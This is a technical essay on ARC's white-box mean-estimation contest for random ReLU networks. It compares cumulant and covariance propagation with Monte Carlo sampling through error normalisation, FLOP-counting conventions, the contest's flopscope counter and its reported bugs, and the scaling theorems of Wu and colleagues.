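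The contest provides a check on these numbers. In AIcrowd's networks, a ReLU also follows the last matrix, which halves the mean square of each output to 1 and makes the predicted variance $1 - \cos\theta_L$. At depth 8 the predicted variance is 0.17 and the measured variance is 0.18. The predicted MSE of an all-zeros answer is $\cos\theta_8 = 0.83$, which matches the figure in WhestBench's *Scoring Model*. For a later round with 32 layers, the rule gives a variance of about 0.025, while *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of contestants' write-ups, reports a calibrated value of 0.0405. Part of the gap is probably because, at finite width, the length of the activation vector also varies from input to input, which adds variance that the rule leaves out.

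Raw scores from the two rounds are therefore hard to compare. Covariance propagation has a raw MSE of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ at depth 8, and *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation*, a contestant's write-up, reports $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ at depth 32. The raw error is 2.3 times as large at depth 32, but dividing each MSE by the variance for its round gives $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$, a tenfold increase. The method was as accurate as about 4,900 Monte Carlo samples on the shallower networks and about 480 on the deeper ones.

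Normalised MSE is the right measure for comparing an estimator with sampling, but it can rise with depth even if the estimator's raw MSE stays the same. A method with the same raw MSE at 2 and 12 layers would have a normalised MSE five times higher at 12, because sampling is easier at that depth.

### What an average over networks hides

A score averaged over random networks measures how well an estimator does on a typical draw of the weights, not its error on a particular network that someone is interested in.

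The bias of a deterministic estimator is as likely to be positive as negative on a random network. If we flip the sign of every entry in the last matrix, the true average of each output changes sign, and so does the estimate from mean or covariance propagation, so the error changes sign too. The two networks are equally likely, so the signed errors cancel over many networks, and averaging them would make the estimator look unbiased. The score uses squared errors because they don't cancel.

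The mean squared error gives a weak guarantee for a single network. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks have a squared error more than 100 times the mean. This bound applies only to networks drawn from the same distribution as the test networks, and it doesn't show whether a particular network is in that 1%.

A sampling estimate comes with its own error bar, and one could also use sampling to check a heuristic estimate. But to detect a bias of size $b$, the check needs noise smaller than $b$, which takes more than $\sigma^2/b^2$ samples, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample. Those samples alone give an estimate at least as accurate as the heuristic one, so the heuristic no longer saves compute. Evaluators therefore do the comparison once, on networks where they have enough compute for it, and rely on the result for other networks of the same kind.

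The number of networks needed depends on the size of the difference being measured. Five seeds at width 256 give 1,280 squared errors, but these errors are not independent, because the 256 neurons of one network share all their hidden layers. Wu and colleagues report error bars too small to read on a logarithmic scale, which is good enough when the gap to sampling is a factor of ten or more, but small differences need more care. jamesrahenry describes an experiment by the contestant ely2sh, who used a fixed set of inputs that could be rotated as a whole. On a single network, the MSE varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4 across ten rotations, and the ranking of rotations on one half of the data did not carry over to the other half. ely2sh then tested 16 rotations on 400 networks and held out 200 of them for the final comparison.

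### Separating bias from variance

Many of the contest estimators combine sampling with formulas, so they have both bias and variance. Knowing the size of each is useful because extra samples reduce only the variance.

The direct method is to run the estimator $R$ times on the same network with fresh random numbers each time. Let $e_1$ be the average MSE of the single runs and $e_R$ the MSE of their mean. If one run has bias $b$ and variance $v$, then on average

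$$e_1 = b^2 + v, \qquad e_R = b^2 + \frac{v}{R}.$$

Averaging the runs divides the variance by $R$ and does nothing to the bias. Solving the two equations gives

$$v = \frac{R}{R-1}\,(e_1 - e_R), \qquad b^2 = \frac{R\,e_R - e_1}{R-1}.$$

For three runs, these become $v = \tfrac32(e_1 - e_3)$ and $b^2 = \tfrac32 e_3 - \tfrac12 e_1$.

One contestant reported having used $e_3$ itself as the squared bias. This is an easy mistake, since averaging does remove variance, but a third of it is still there. Suppose an unbiased estimator has a variance of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Then $e_3$ is $10^{-6}$, and the contestant's reading would put the squared bias at $10^{-6}$ when it is zero. The error had led the contestant to fail at least one method for bias. The corrected value was about $-2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is consistent with zero. (A squared bias cannot be negative, but the formula subtracts one noisy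 number from another, so its result can be.)

The variance $v$ does not depend on the ground truth, because $e_1 - e_R$ is the average squared distance of the runs from their mean. The runs are all compared with the same reference value, so averaging them does not remove the noise in that value, and the formula includes it in the bias. The smallest squared bias that replicates can detect is therefore about $\sigma^2/M$, the same noise floor as before.

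A second method runs the estimator once at each of two sample budgets, $N_1$ and $N_2$. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* assumes that the MSE has the form $b^2 + cN^{-p}$. With $q = N_2/N_1$ and measured errors $m_1$ and $m_2$, this gives

$$b^2 = m_1 - \frac{m_1 - m_2}{1 - q^{-p}}.$$

For independent samples $p = 1$. The estimator in the write-up uses quasi-random inputs for the first 31 layers and a formula for the last one. The variance of quasi-random sampling usually falls faster than $1/N$, so $p$ is usually above 1. A larger $p$ makes the subtracted term smaller, so assuming $p = 1$ underestimates the bias. Roughly doubling the budget reduced the MSE from $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. With $p = 1$, this implies that 59% of the original error was bias, and with $p = 2$ the share is 73%. Independent replicates avoid this problem because their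 formulas do not involve $p$.

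## How compute is counted on both sides

An estimator's variance-normalised error determines how many samples would be needed to match its accuracy. The estimator beats sampling if that number is larger than the number of forward passes one could run with the same compute. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

### Why FLOPs and not seconds

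Running time depends on the machine and varies from run to run, while a FLOP count depends only on the sizes of the arrays, so anyone can reproduce it or calculate it in advance. AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, part of the documentation for the contest's counting software, gives these reasons for counting FLOPs. Wu and colleagues chose FLOPs because seconds are more sensitive to implementation details. In the contest, ARC wanted to minimise the advantage of heavily optimised numerical code so that contestants could concentrate on algorithms.

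A FLOP count leaves out much of what makes a program fast or slow. Moving data around takes time but involves no arithmetic, and large arrays need a lot of moving. A full table of third-order cumulants at width 256 holds 16.8 million numbers, about 67 megabytes in single precision. A full fourth-order table holds 4.3 billion, about 17 gigabytes. Plain sampling only has to keep the current batch of activations and a running total. Samples are also independent, so a thousand machines can share the work, whereas cumulant propagation has to finish one layer before it starts the next. (The matrix products inside a layer do run well in parallel.)

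A simple count also gives unequal operations the same weight. A double-precision multiplication counts as one FLOP, the same as a single-precision one, although it handles twice as many bits. An exponential often counts as one operation too, but AIcrowd puts it at about 14 floating-point instructions. Most of these omissions favour the heuristic estimators, because sampling consists almost entirely of matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute very efficiently.

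### A cost example

A network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers has five weight matrices. Multiplying a list of 256 numbers by one of these matrices takes $256^2$ multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition), so one forward pass takes $5 \times 256^2 = 327{,}680$ multiply-adds. The ReLUs add only 1,024 comparisons, which we can ignore.

Covariance propagation has to compute $W\Sigma W^\top$ for each weight matrix. This takes two products of $256 \times 256$ matrices, at $256^3 \approx 16.8$ million multiply-adds each. Dividing the total by the cost of a forward pass gives

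$$\frac{5 \times 2 \times 256^3}{5 \times 256^2} = 2 \times 256 = 512.$$

Covariance propagation thus uses about as much compute as 512 samples, so it needs a normalised MSE below $1/512 \approx 0.002$ to beat sampling. The number of matrices cancels, so the equivalent compute is $2n$ samples at any depth.

Mean propagation uses far less compute because it never multiplies two matrices together. Wu and colleagues count it as about 1.7 forward passes on this network. Their basic third-order algorithm takes more than 60,000, so they developed a version that uses less compute and stores the third-order cumulants in factorised form.

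The figure of 512 samples is only one reasonable answer. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so the second of the two products only needs to fill in half of its entries, which reduces the count to about 384 samples. The two ends of the network also need less work. The first covariance is just $WW^\top$, which takes one product, and the last matrix needs no covariance if we only want the mean output. That leaves seven products instead of ten, or 358 samples even without using symmetry. Wu and colleagues report a leading term of $7n^3L$ FLOPs for their own version, or about 720 samples, so their program must do more work per layer than the two products.

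These differences matter when the two methods are close. On the contest's 32-layer networks, covariance propagation was about as accurate as 480 samples, so it narrowly loses to sampling if its compute is counted as 512 samples and wins if it is counted as 384. On the 8-layer networks, it was about as accurate as 4,900 samples and wins under any of these counts.

### One FLOP or two

People disagree about whether a multiply-add is one FLOP or two. UT Austin's *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops*, from a linear algebra course, follows the textbook convention of two. Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count* documents a popular counter for neural networks that uses one, and warns that "Flop is not a well-defined concept."

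| Count | One multiply-add | One forward pass of the example network |
|---|---|---|
| UT Austin | 2 FLOPs | 655,360 |
| Wu and colleagues, extended PyTorch counter | 2 FLOPs | 655,360 |
| Detectron2, fvcore counter | 1 FLOP | 327,680 |
| AIcrowd, documentation of the contest's counter | 1 FLOP | 327,680 |
| WhestBench, published costs of the contest's baselines | apparently 2 FLOPs | 655,360 |

The last two rows concern the same contest but give different FLOP counts per multiply-add. WhestBench reports about 404 million FLOPs for covariance propagation on the 8-layer networks. The method needs about 201 million multiply-adds when it exploits symmetry, so the published figure is consistent with counting two FLOPs per multiply-add. The documentation and the baseline figures presumably describe different versions of the counter.

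The convention doesn't affect a comparison as long as both sides use the same one, but it is easy to mix them. For example, dividing WhestBench's 404 million by the 524,288 multiply-adds of a contest forward pass gives 770 samples as the compute for covariance propagation, when the right answer is 385. The contest's first budget of $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs is enough for about 65,000 forward passes under one convention and 130,000 under the other.

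### The choices behind the published results

Wu and colleagues started from the FLOP counter in PyTorch, a machine learning library. It counts matrix multiplications but not entrywise arithmetic, such as adding two arrays element by element. Cumulant propagation does a lot of entrywise arithmetic at each ReLU and sampling does very little, so Wu and colleagues added this arithmetic to the count, a choice that favours sampling.

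The paper's main text and its appendix on counting are not quite consistent about which operations use the FLOPs. The main text attributes almost all the FLOPs on both sides to matrix products, while the appendix describes a large portion of cumulant propagation's FLOPs as entrywise. The cost formulas suggest that the lower-order terms are not negligible. The formula for the basic third-order algorithm begins $\tfrac73 n^4L + 252\,n^3L$, and at width 256 the second term is 42% as large as the first.

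The adjustment for symmetry favours the heuristic estimators. The order of the neurons in a cumulant doesn't matter, so a full table of third-order cumulants holds the value for any three different neurons six times. Wu and colleagues' programs store the full tables and do the redundant arithmetic, but the published counts leave that arithmetic out.

To see how large the adjustment is, consider how a matrix multiplication changes a table of order $d$. The program applies the weight matrix to one index of the table at a time. After $i$ steps, the $i$ new indices are interchangeable among themselves, and so are the $d - i$ old ones. Only about one entry in $i!\,(d-i)!$ is then distinct. Averaging over the $d$ steps gives the fraction of the work that an efficient program would have to do:

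$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{i!\,(d-i)!}.$$

For covariances this is 3/4, the saving we found above. For third-order cumulants it is the average of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/6, or 7/18, and for fourth-order cumulants it is 5/32. The real fourth-order program therefore does more than six times the arithmetic counted for this step.

A count can reasonably leave out work that a better program would avoid, provided that someone could write such a program. For fairness and simplicity, Wu and colleagues ignored methods other researchers have found for multiplying symmetric tables with even less compute, though these would have made their count more favourable.

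They also assumed ordinary matrix multiplication for every algorithm, ruling out methods such as Strassen's, which multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices with fewer than $n^3$ multiplications. This looks roughly neutral, because sampling can use such methods too. Running a batch of inputs through a layer is a product of two matrices, and the contestant skye_nygaard used such methods for sampling.

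The cost is a polynomial in the width and depth, so Wu and colleagues did not have to run the counter on every network. They fitted the polynomial to counts from a few small networks and checked that it was exact on others.

### Results in seconds

Wu and colleagues also timed their programs on B200 GPUs, using networks of width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers. Compared with sampling, the heuristic estimators did worse in seconds than in FLOPs. Wu and colleagues claim a clear win in seconds only at two hidden layers, where the lead in FLOPs was around a factor of 1,000 and could shrink a lot without disappearing.

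Wu and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between run times and FLOP counts. The programs spend most of their time on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which run in slow, pure Python code. They also do redundant arithmetic on symmetric tables, which the FLOP count leaves out. Wu and colleagues expect that better programs would bring the times much closer to the FLOP counts, especially for wide networks, but they have not written such programs.

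The redundant arithmetic accounts for a factor of about 2.6 for third-order tables and 6.4 for fourth-order ones, and a program could in principle avoid it. It is harder to tell how much time better code would save in the ReLU steps. For now, the evidence that cumulant propagation beats sampling on networks with more than two hidden layers is based on FLOPs, and someone with a GPU may well get an answer sooner by sampling.

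### The contest's counter

The contest needed a way to count compute that contestants could not easily dispute or evade, so AIcrowd wrote flopscope, a replacement for part of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. AIcrowd's *flopscope* describes the purpose as scoring algorithms by their FLOP count so that hardware tuning does not matter. When a program calls an operation, flopscope calculates the operation's FLOP count from the sizes of the arrays and deducts it from the budget. If too little of the budget is left, the operation does not run.

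Flopscope multiplies the basic FLOP count of each operation by a weight. The documentation lists a weight of 1 for an addition, 16 for an exponential, 4 for a Cholesky decomposition (a matrix factorisation) and 0 for reshaping an array. AIcrowd obtained the weights by counting the instructions that a real processor executes. The weights are platform-specific, so the hardware still affects the count somewhat, but the effect is the same for every contestant. Flopscope also counts less compute for symmetric arrays, for the same reason that Wu and colleagues do.

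At first, contestants could also do arithmetic in ordinary code that flopscope could not see. AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer* explains how the contest charged for it. Flopscope divides the running time into the time spent on counted operations, the time spent on its own bookkeeping, and the leftover time $R$, which includes everything else. If $F$ is the number of counted FLOPs, the *effective compute* is

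$$C = F + \lambda R, \qquad \lambda = 10^{11} \text{ FLOPs per second}.$$

An estimator that spent 0.68 seconds of leftover time on a network would have used up the entire first-round budget of $6.8 \times 10^{10}$, even with no counted FLOPs. AIcrowd wanted to let people write any Python they liked and still count its compute against the budget.

Counting each second as a fixed number of FLOPs is accurate only for code that runs at exactly that rate. If a contestant's own code performed $10^{12}$ FLOPs per second, only a tenth of them would be counted. ARC had wanted to remove the advantage of writing faster code, but shortly before the Phase 1 deadline, a contestant complained in the forum thread *Rules clarification* that the public ranking seemed to depend heavily on who could write the fastest code outside the counter.

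The penalty for leftover time also brought back the variability that FLOPs were meant to avoid. In AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions*, a contestant reported that the same code, submitted on two consecutive days, had the same FLOPs and running time but a much larger penalty on the second day. AIcrowd had changed how flopscope divided time among its three categories, and it re-evaluated every submission received up to then.

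AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* sets out stricter rules for the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026. All computation must go through flopscope, and $\lambda$ is zero, so effective compute is the number of counted FLOPs. Leftover time may not exceed 0.4 seconds per network and is for loops and bookkeeping, not serious arithmetic. The rules ban compiled code, other numerical libraries and running several threads at once. AIcrowd's reason is that the measurement is meaningful only if it counts everyone's computation in the same way.

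These rules are better suited to testing which algorithm needs less arithmetic. They also make the contest less informative about speed, because an estimator's running time no longer affects its score unless it hits a limit. The total time limit is 120 seconds per network.

### Mistakes in the prices

With the loophole for outside code closed, the result still depends on how much compute flopscope counts for each operation, and some of the early counts were wrong. williawa, in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides*, reported that flopscope undercounted the compute for solving many systems of linear equations at once, and that the top submission at the time exploited this. AIcrowd confirmed the bug and promised to re-evaluate the affected submissions after fixing it. jtel, in *[flopscope] Bug report*, described another bug, in which flopscope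 assigned a negative count to multiplying certain empty arrays, which increased the remaining budget.

The largest correction concerned precision and data movement. Previously, multiplying two complex numbers counted the same as multiplying two real numbers, although it takes six real operations, and copying an array counted as zero FLOPs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* reports that many submissions had exploited gaps in the old rules to get artificially low counts. The new rules count a double-precision multiplication as 2 FLOPs, a complex multiplication as at least 6, and copying as 1 FLOP per number. Because NumPy uses double precision by default, AIcrowd warned contestants who had never considered precision that their FLOP counts had roughly doubled.

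A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of flopscope was used. A twofold lead measured before the correction could come entirely from the choice of number format. Only a much larger error in counting compute could explain a hundredfold lead.

Contestants could also tamper with the counter itself, which ARC warned at launch was "definitely hackable", for instance by altering the constants or running totals it keeps in memory. ARC held contestants responsible for avoiding such hacks, even when a language model had written their code. In Phase 2, AIcrowd runs automated checks on every submission, and a person reviews anything the checks cannot settle.

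### Costs that neither side pays

The budget covers only the work done on each new network. AIcrowd's *Estimator Contract* allows a one-time setup step, which doesn't count towards the budget, and contestants may submit files of precomputed data, such as a table of Gaussian integrals or a carefully chosen set of inputs. These files can't contain the answers, because contestants don't know the test networks in advance, but they can contain a lot of information about random networks in general.

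Whether it is fair to leave out this compute depends on how often people use the estimator. If someone uses $10^{15}$ FLOPs to build a table and then applies it to a million networks, the table adds $10^9$ FLOPs to each estimate, about 1.5% of the first-round budget. Someone analysing a single network should count all $10^{15}$ FLOPs, and would probably do better to use them for sampling.

Tuning can also take a lot of compute that the score leaves out. One public test set contains 100 networks with ground truth from $10^9$ samples each, which took $10^{11}$ forward passes to produce, about 1.5 million times as many as one estimate may use. A contestant can use this ground truth to adjust the constants in an estimator until its error on these networks is small. Wu and colleagues also varied the highest order of cumulants and compared the results with the ground truth. A user without a ground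 truth would have to choose the order in advance, and on narrow or deep networks a higher order can make the estimate worse.

FLOP counts also leave out the work of developing a heuristic estimator. Christiano et al. introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and it took years of further work to produce the algorithms that Wu et al. tested. These handle one kind of network, and a different architecture would need new derivations. Sampling requires no such work. The difference matters little to ARC's research question but a lot to anyone deciding which method to use.

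Sampling also involves a few operations that aren't counted, but they use little compute. AIcrowd's documentation has listed random number generation both as zero FLOPs and as one FLOP per number. Even at 16 FLOPs per number, the same as an exponential, generating the 256 random inputs for one forward pass of the example network would add only 0.6% to the pass's FLOP count.

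## What has been proved about cost and error

To compare cumulant propagation with sampling, we need to know the algorithm's compute and error at each order $K$. Wu and colleagues derived both for random networks as the width $n$ grows. Their algorithm alternates between a linear step for each weight matrix and an activation step for each hidden layer.

### The linear step

Let $X$ be the activations that enter a layer and $Z = WX$ the numbers that its neurons pass to the ReLU. A cumulant of sums is a sum of cumulants, and constants multiply out, so the cumulants of $Z$ follow exactly from those of $X$:

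$$\kappa[Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_r}] = \sum_{j_1,\dots,j_r} W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\;\kappa[X_{j_1},\dots,X_{j_r}].$$

For $r=1$ this is $W\mu$, and for $r=2$ it is $W\Sigma W^\top$. The program multiplies $W$ into one index at a time. Each of the $n^r$ entries takes $n$ multiply-adds per index, so order $r$ takes about $n^{r+1}$ multiply-adds. The highest order, $K$, dominates, so the linear step takes about $n^{K+1}$ multiply-adds per layer, and it introduces no new error.

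### The activation step

All the approximation happens at the activation function $\phi$. The tool for it is the Hermite polynomials: $\mathrm{He}_0(z) = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$ and so on, each uncorrelated with all lower-degree polynomials when $z$ is a standard Gaussian. Suppose a neuron has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ before the activation, and let $Y$ be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The neuron's $k$-th *Hermite coefficient* is

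$$\hat\phi_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

Integration by parts shows that $\hat\phi_k$ is the average of the $k$-th derivative of $\phi$ over $Y$. The coefficient $\hat\phi_0$ is the average output, and $\hat\phi_1$ is the average slope. The slope of the ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so $\hat\phi_1 = \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that the neuron is active. For the ReLU, $\hat\phi_2$ is the density of $Y$ at the kink, $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)/\sigma$.

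If $Z$ is Gaussian, these coefficients give the covariance of two outputs as a series, which Wright, Nakahira and Moura had already derived:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_{k,i}\,\hat\phi_{k,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k.$$

The covariance between two different neurons is about $1/\sqrt n$, so each term is roughly $1/\sqrt n$ times the size of the one before. For a wide network, the first few terms are enough.

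Higher orders work in the same way. The cumulant of several outputs is a sum of products, and each product contains one Hermite coefficient per neuron and enough cumulants of $Z$ to link all the neurons together. For three different neurons, the largest terms are

$$\hat\phi_{1,i}\,\hat\phi_{1,j}\,\hat\phi_{1,k}\,\kappa[Z_i,Z_j,Z_k] \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\phi_{1,i}\,\hat\phi_{2,j}\,\hat\phi_{1,k}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_j,Z_k],$$

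together with two more like the second, with $i$ or $k$ in the middle. All of them are of size $1/n$. The product of two covariances is there even when $Z$ is exactly Gaussian, so the ReLU creates third-order cumulants where there were none.

When truncated at order $K$, the algorithm keeps cumulants up to that order and can drop from each sum every term whose mean square over random weights is $O(n^{-K})$.

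### Covariance propagation, line by line

For $K = 2$ the whole algorithm fits in five steps.

1. Set $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma = I$, the exact mean and covariance of the input.
2. For the next weight matrix $W$, replace $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^\top$.
3. If this was the last matrix, return $\mu$. Otherwise take a Gaussian $Y_i$ with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ for each neuron $i$, and compute $a_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)]$, $b_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)^2]$ and the first Hermite coefficient $c_i$.
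4. Replace $\mu_i$ by $a_i$, each variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ by $b_i - a_i^2$, and each covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ by $c_i c_j \Sigma_{ij}$.
5. Go back to step 2.

For the ReLU, $a_i$ is the formula derived earlier for the average of a ReLU, $c_i$ is $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)$, and

$$b_i = (\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) + \mu_i\sigma_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

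At the first hidden layer, all means are zero, so every $c_i$ is 1/2. Step 4 then divides each covariance by four and multiplies each variance by 0.341.

Step 4 uses only the first term of the covariance series, which is a good approximation only if different neurons are weakly correlated. In the earlier example, where two hidden neurons always hold the same value, this approximation gives a covariance of 0.25 after the ReLU, but the true value is 0.341. The algorithm would therefore return 0.17 for an output that is always zero, compared with 0.33 when the neurons are treated as independent. The error is still large, but random weights almost never produce such a pair.

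### Two corrections

The algorithm adds several details to ARC's original cumulant propagation, which ARC says it discovered because it decided to measure its work against sampling. Without two of these details, the error stops falling as the network gets wider.

One concerns cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The simplest is a variance. For a variance, the later terms of the series above do not become negligible as width grows, because $\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_i]$ is of order 1 at any width. For a standard Gaussian input to a ReLU, the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, a 27% error however wide the network is. Step 4 avoids this by computing the variance as $b_i - a_i^2$, which requires the average of $\phi^2$ as well as of $\phi$.

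The same trick works at higher orders. For a third-order cumulant that contains neuron $i$ twice,

$$\kappa[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i)^2,\phi(Z_j)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z_i)]\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)].$$

The right-hand side contains only covariances between different neurons, for which the series does shrink. Wu and colleagues call cumulants between powers of different neurons *power cumulants*. The algorithm expands the powers of $\phi$ in Hermite coefficients, computes the power cumulants, and converts them back.

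The other correction applies when $K$ is odd, because of the size of the cumulants of $Z$. Suppose for simplicity that the activations $X_j$ are independent. The order-$r$ cumulant of neurons $i_1,\dots,i_r$ is then $\sum_j W_{i_1j}\cdots W_{i_rj}\,\kappa_r[X_j]$, where $\kappa_r[X_j]$ is the order-$r$ cumulant of $X_j$. Each of the $n$ terms contains $r$ weights of size about $1/\sqrt n$. If the neurons are all different, the terms have random signs and largely cancel, so the total is about $\sqrt n \cdot n^{-r/2}$. If every neuron appears an even number of times, the weights form squares, so the terms do not cancel and the total is about $n \cdot n^{-r/2}$.

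| Order $r$ | Typical size, general case | Typical size, every neuron an even number of times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $1$ |
| 3 | $n^{-1}$ | – |
| 4 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| 5 | $n^{-2}$ | – |
| 6 | $n^{-5/2}$ | $n^{-2}$ |

For polynomial activations, Wu and colleagues prove that these sizes are upper bounds without assuming independence.

To reach an MSE of $n^{-K}$, the algorithm can ignore cumulants of size $n^{-K/2}$ or less. For $K=1$, it can ignore the covariances but not the variances. For $K=2$, it can ignore all cumulants of third order and higher. For $K=3$, it can ignore most fourth-order cumulants, but not those such as $\kappa[Z_i,Z_i,Z_j,Z_j]$, which are of size $1/n$.

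The algorithm keeps track of only the total of these exceptions over all neurons, which Wu and colleagues call the *full trace*. In mean propagation ($K=1$), this is the sum of the variances. The algorithm stores their average $\bar\sigma^2$ and estimates the variance of neuron $i$ in the next layer as $\bar\sigma^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2$. This works because each neuron adds up contributions from all $n$ neurons in the layer below, so differences between their variances mostly average out. The remaining error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is small enough for $K=1$.

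### Storing third-order cumulants in factors

At order 3, a full table has $n^3$ entries and the linear step costs $n^4$. But the table has a lot of structure. The term with two covariances, for example, is a product of one function of $i$ and $j$ and another of $j$ and $k$. Wu and colleagues therefore write the table as

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{t=1}^{J} A_{it}\,B_{jt}\,C_{kt},$$

averaged over the six orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices with $n$ rows and $J$ columns. To apply the linear step, the program multiplies each of the three by $W$, which costs about $n^2J$. If $J$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, the cost is of order $n^3$ instead of $n^4$. The activation step adds new columns to the three matrices, and the program never has to write out the full table.

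This *factorised* version returns the same estimate as the basic one, and a similar construction saves a factor of $n$ for every $K \ge 3$. For $K=1$ and $K=2$ the two versions are identical.

The drawback is that each layer adds $6n$ columns to each factor, so after $\ell$ layers each has $6n\ell$ columns, and the total compute is proportional to $L^2$ instead of $L$. The three factors together hold $18n^2\ell$ numbers. At width 256, that exceeds the $n^3$ entries of the full table after about 14 layers.

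Wu and colleagues also describe an *augmented* version that keeps more than a single number from the next order of cumulants. For $K=3$, it keeps an $n \times n$ table of partial sums of fourth-order cumulants. This reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change how fast the error falls with width. The two changes can be combined.

### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 makes the following assumptions:

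- The number of hidden layers $L$ is fixed, and so are the activation functions, which are polynomials.
- The weights are independent draws from $\mathcal{N}(0, 2/n)$.
- The tolerance $\varepsilon(n) \le 1$ may shrink as the width grows, but no faster than some power of $1/n$.

Under these conditions, the basic version of cumulant propagation runs in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, and its MSE on every output neuron, averaged over the weights, is $O(\varepsilon^2)$ as $n \to \infty$. Sampling takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes, each requiring time of about $n^2$, so the estimator matches it up to a constant factor. The theorem therefore proves ARC's matching sampling principle for wide networks of this kind.

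Theorem 5.2 adds the condition $\varepsilon^2 = O(1/n^2)$ and, using the factorised version, improves the time to $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, a factor of $n$ faster than sampling.

Wu and colleagues prove by induction on the layers that every estimated cumulant has a mean squared error at most of order $n^{-K}$. The bound holds at the input because the algorithm describes the input exactly. If the bound holds at one layer, the next layer's error has two sources. Old errors carry over, multiplied by factors that do not grow with $n$, and the activation step drops new terms, whose mean square is at most of order $n^{-K}$. So the bound holds at the next layer too, with a larger constant. After a fixed number of layers the constant is still independent of $n$, but the depth has to be fixed because the proof does not limit how quickly the constant grows from layer to layer.

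Wu and colleagues give this argument in most detail for a simplified algorithm that multiplies out the polynomial activations and uses no Hermite coefficients. They then adapt the argument to the algorithm described above.

The proof also bounds the mean of every higher power of the error, not just the mean squared error that the theorems cover. By Markov's inequality, the share of networks whose error is more than $t$ times $n^{-K/2}$ falls faster than any power of $1/t$ as $t$ grows. This is much stronger than what the bound on the mean squared error alone implies, but it also contains unknown constants.

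### Error and cost, order by order

Ignoring constants and depth, the MSE at order $K$ is about $n^{-K}$. Sampling needs about $n^K$ forward passes to reach the same error, which takes $n^{K+2}$ operations in total.

| Order $K$ | MSE | Cost of sampling | Cost, basic | Cost, factorised | Lead over sampling, basic | Lead, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^3$ | $n^2$ | – | $n$ | – |
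| 2 | $n^{-2}$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | – | $n$ | – |
| 3 | $n^{-3}$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n$ | $n^2$ |
| 4 | $n^{-4}$ | $n^6$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n$ | $n^2$ |

Third-order factorised propagation costs no more than covariance propagation by this measure, and its error is smaller by a factor of $n$.

The leads in the table are a factor of $n$ better than the theorems promise, because the table assumes that the tolerance is exactly $n^{-K}$. In general the user wants $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-k}$ for some $k$ that need not be a whole number, and has to round up to the next whole $K$. Sampling costs $n^{2+k}$, so the basic version has a lead of

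$$\frac{n^{2+k}}{n^{K+1}} = n^{1-(K-k)}.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$, so the lead lies between 1 and $n$. The worst case is a tolerance slightly smaller than $n^{-(K-1)}$, where the user has to use order $K$ but needs hardly any of the extra accuracy. For the factorised version with $K\ge3$, the lead is $n^{2-(K-k)}$, which lies between $n$ and $n^2$.

For a network of width $n = 256$ with all constants set to one, sampling needs about 114,000 samples to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-2.1}$. The algorithm needs $K = 3$, which takes as much compute as 65,536 samples in the basic version and 256 in the factorised one. Sampling therefore takes 1.7 times as much compute as the basic version and about 450 times as much as the factorised one. At $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-3}$ the algorithm takes the same compute as before, but sampling needs 16.8 million samples, so the ratios rise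 to 256 and 65,536.

The rounding also explains why the basic version has to run in time $n^{K+1}$. An algorithm that took time $n^{K+2}$ would be as fast as sampling at $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-K}$, but almost $n$ times slower when $\varepsilon^2$ is slightly smaller than $n^{-(K-1)}$.

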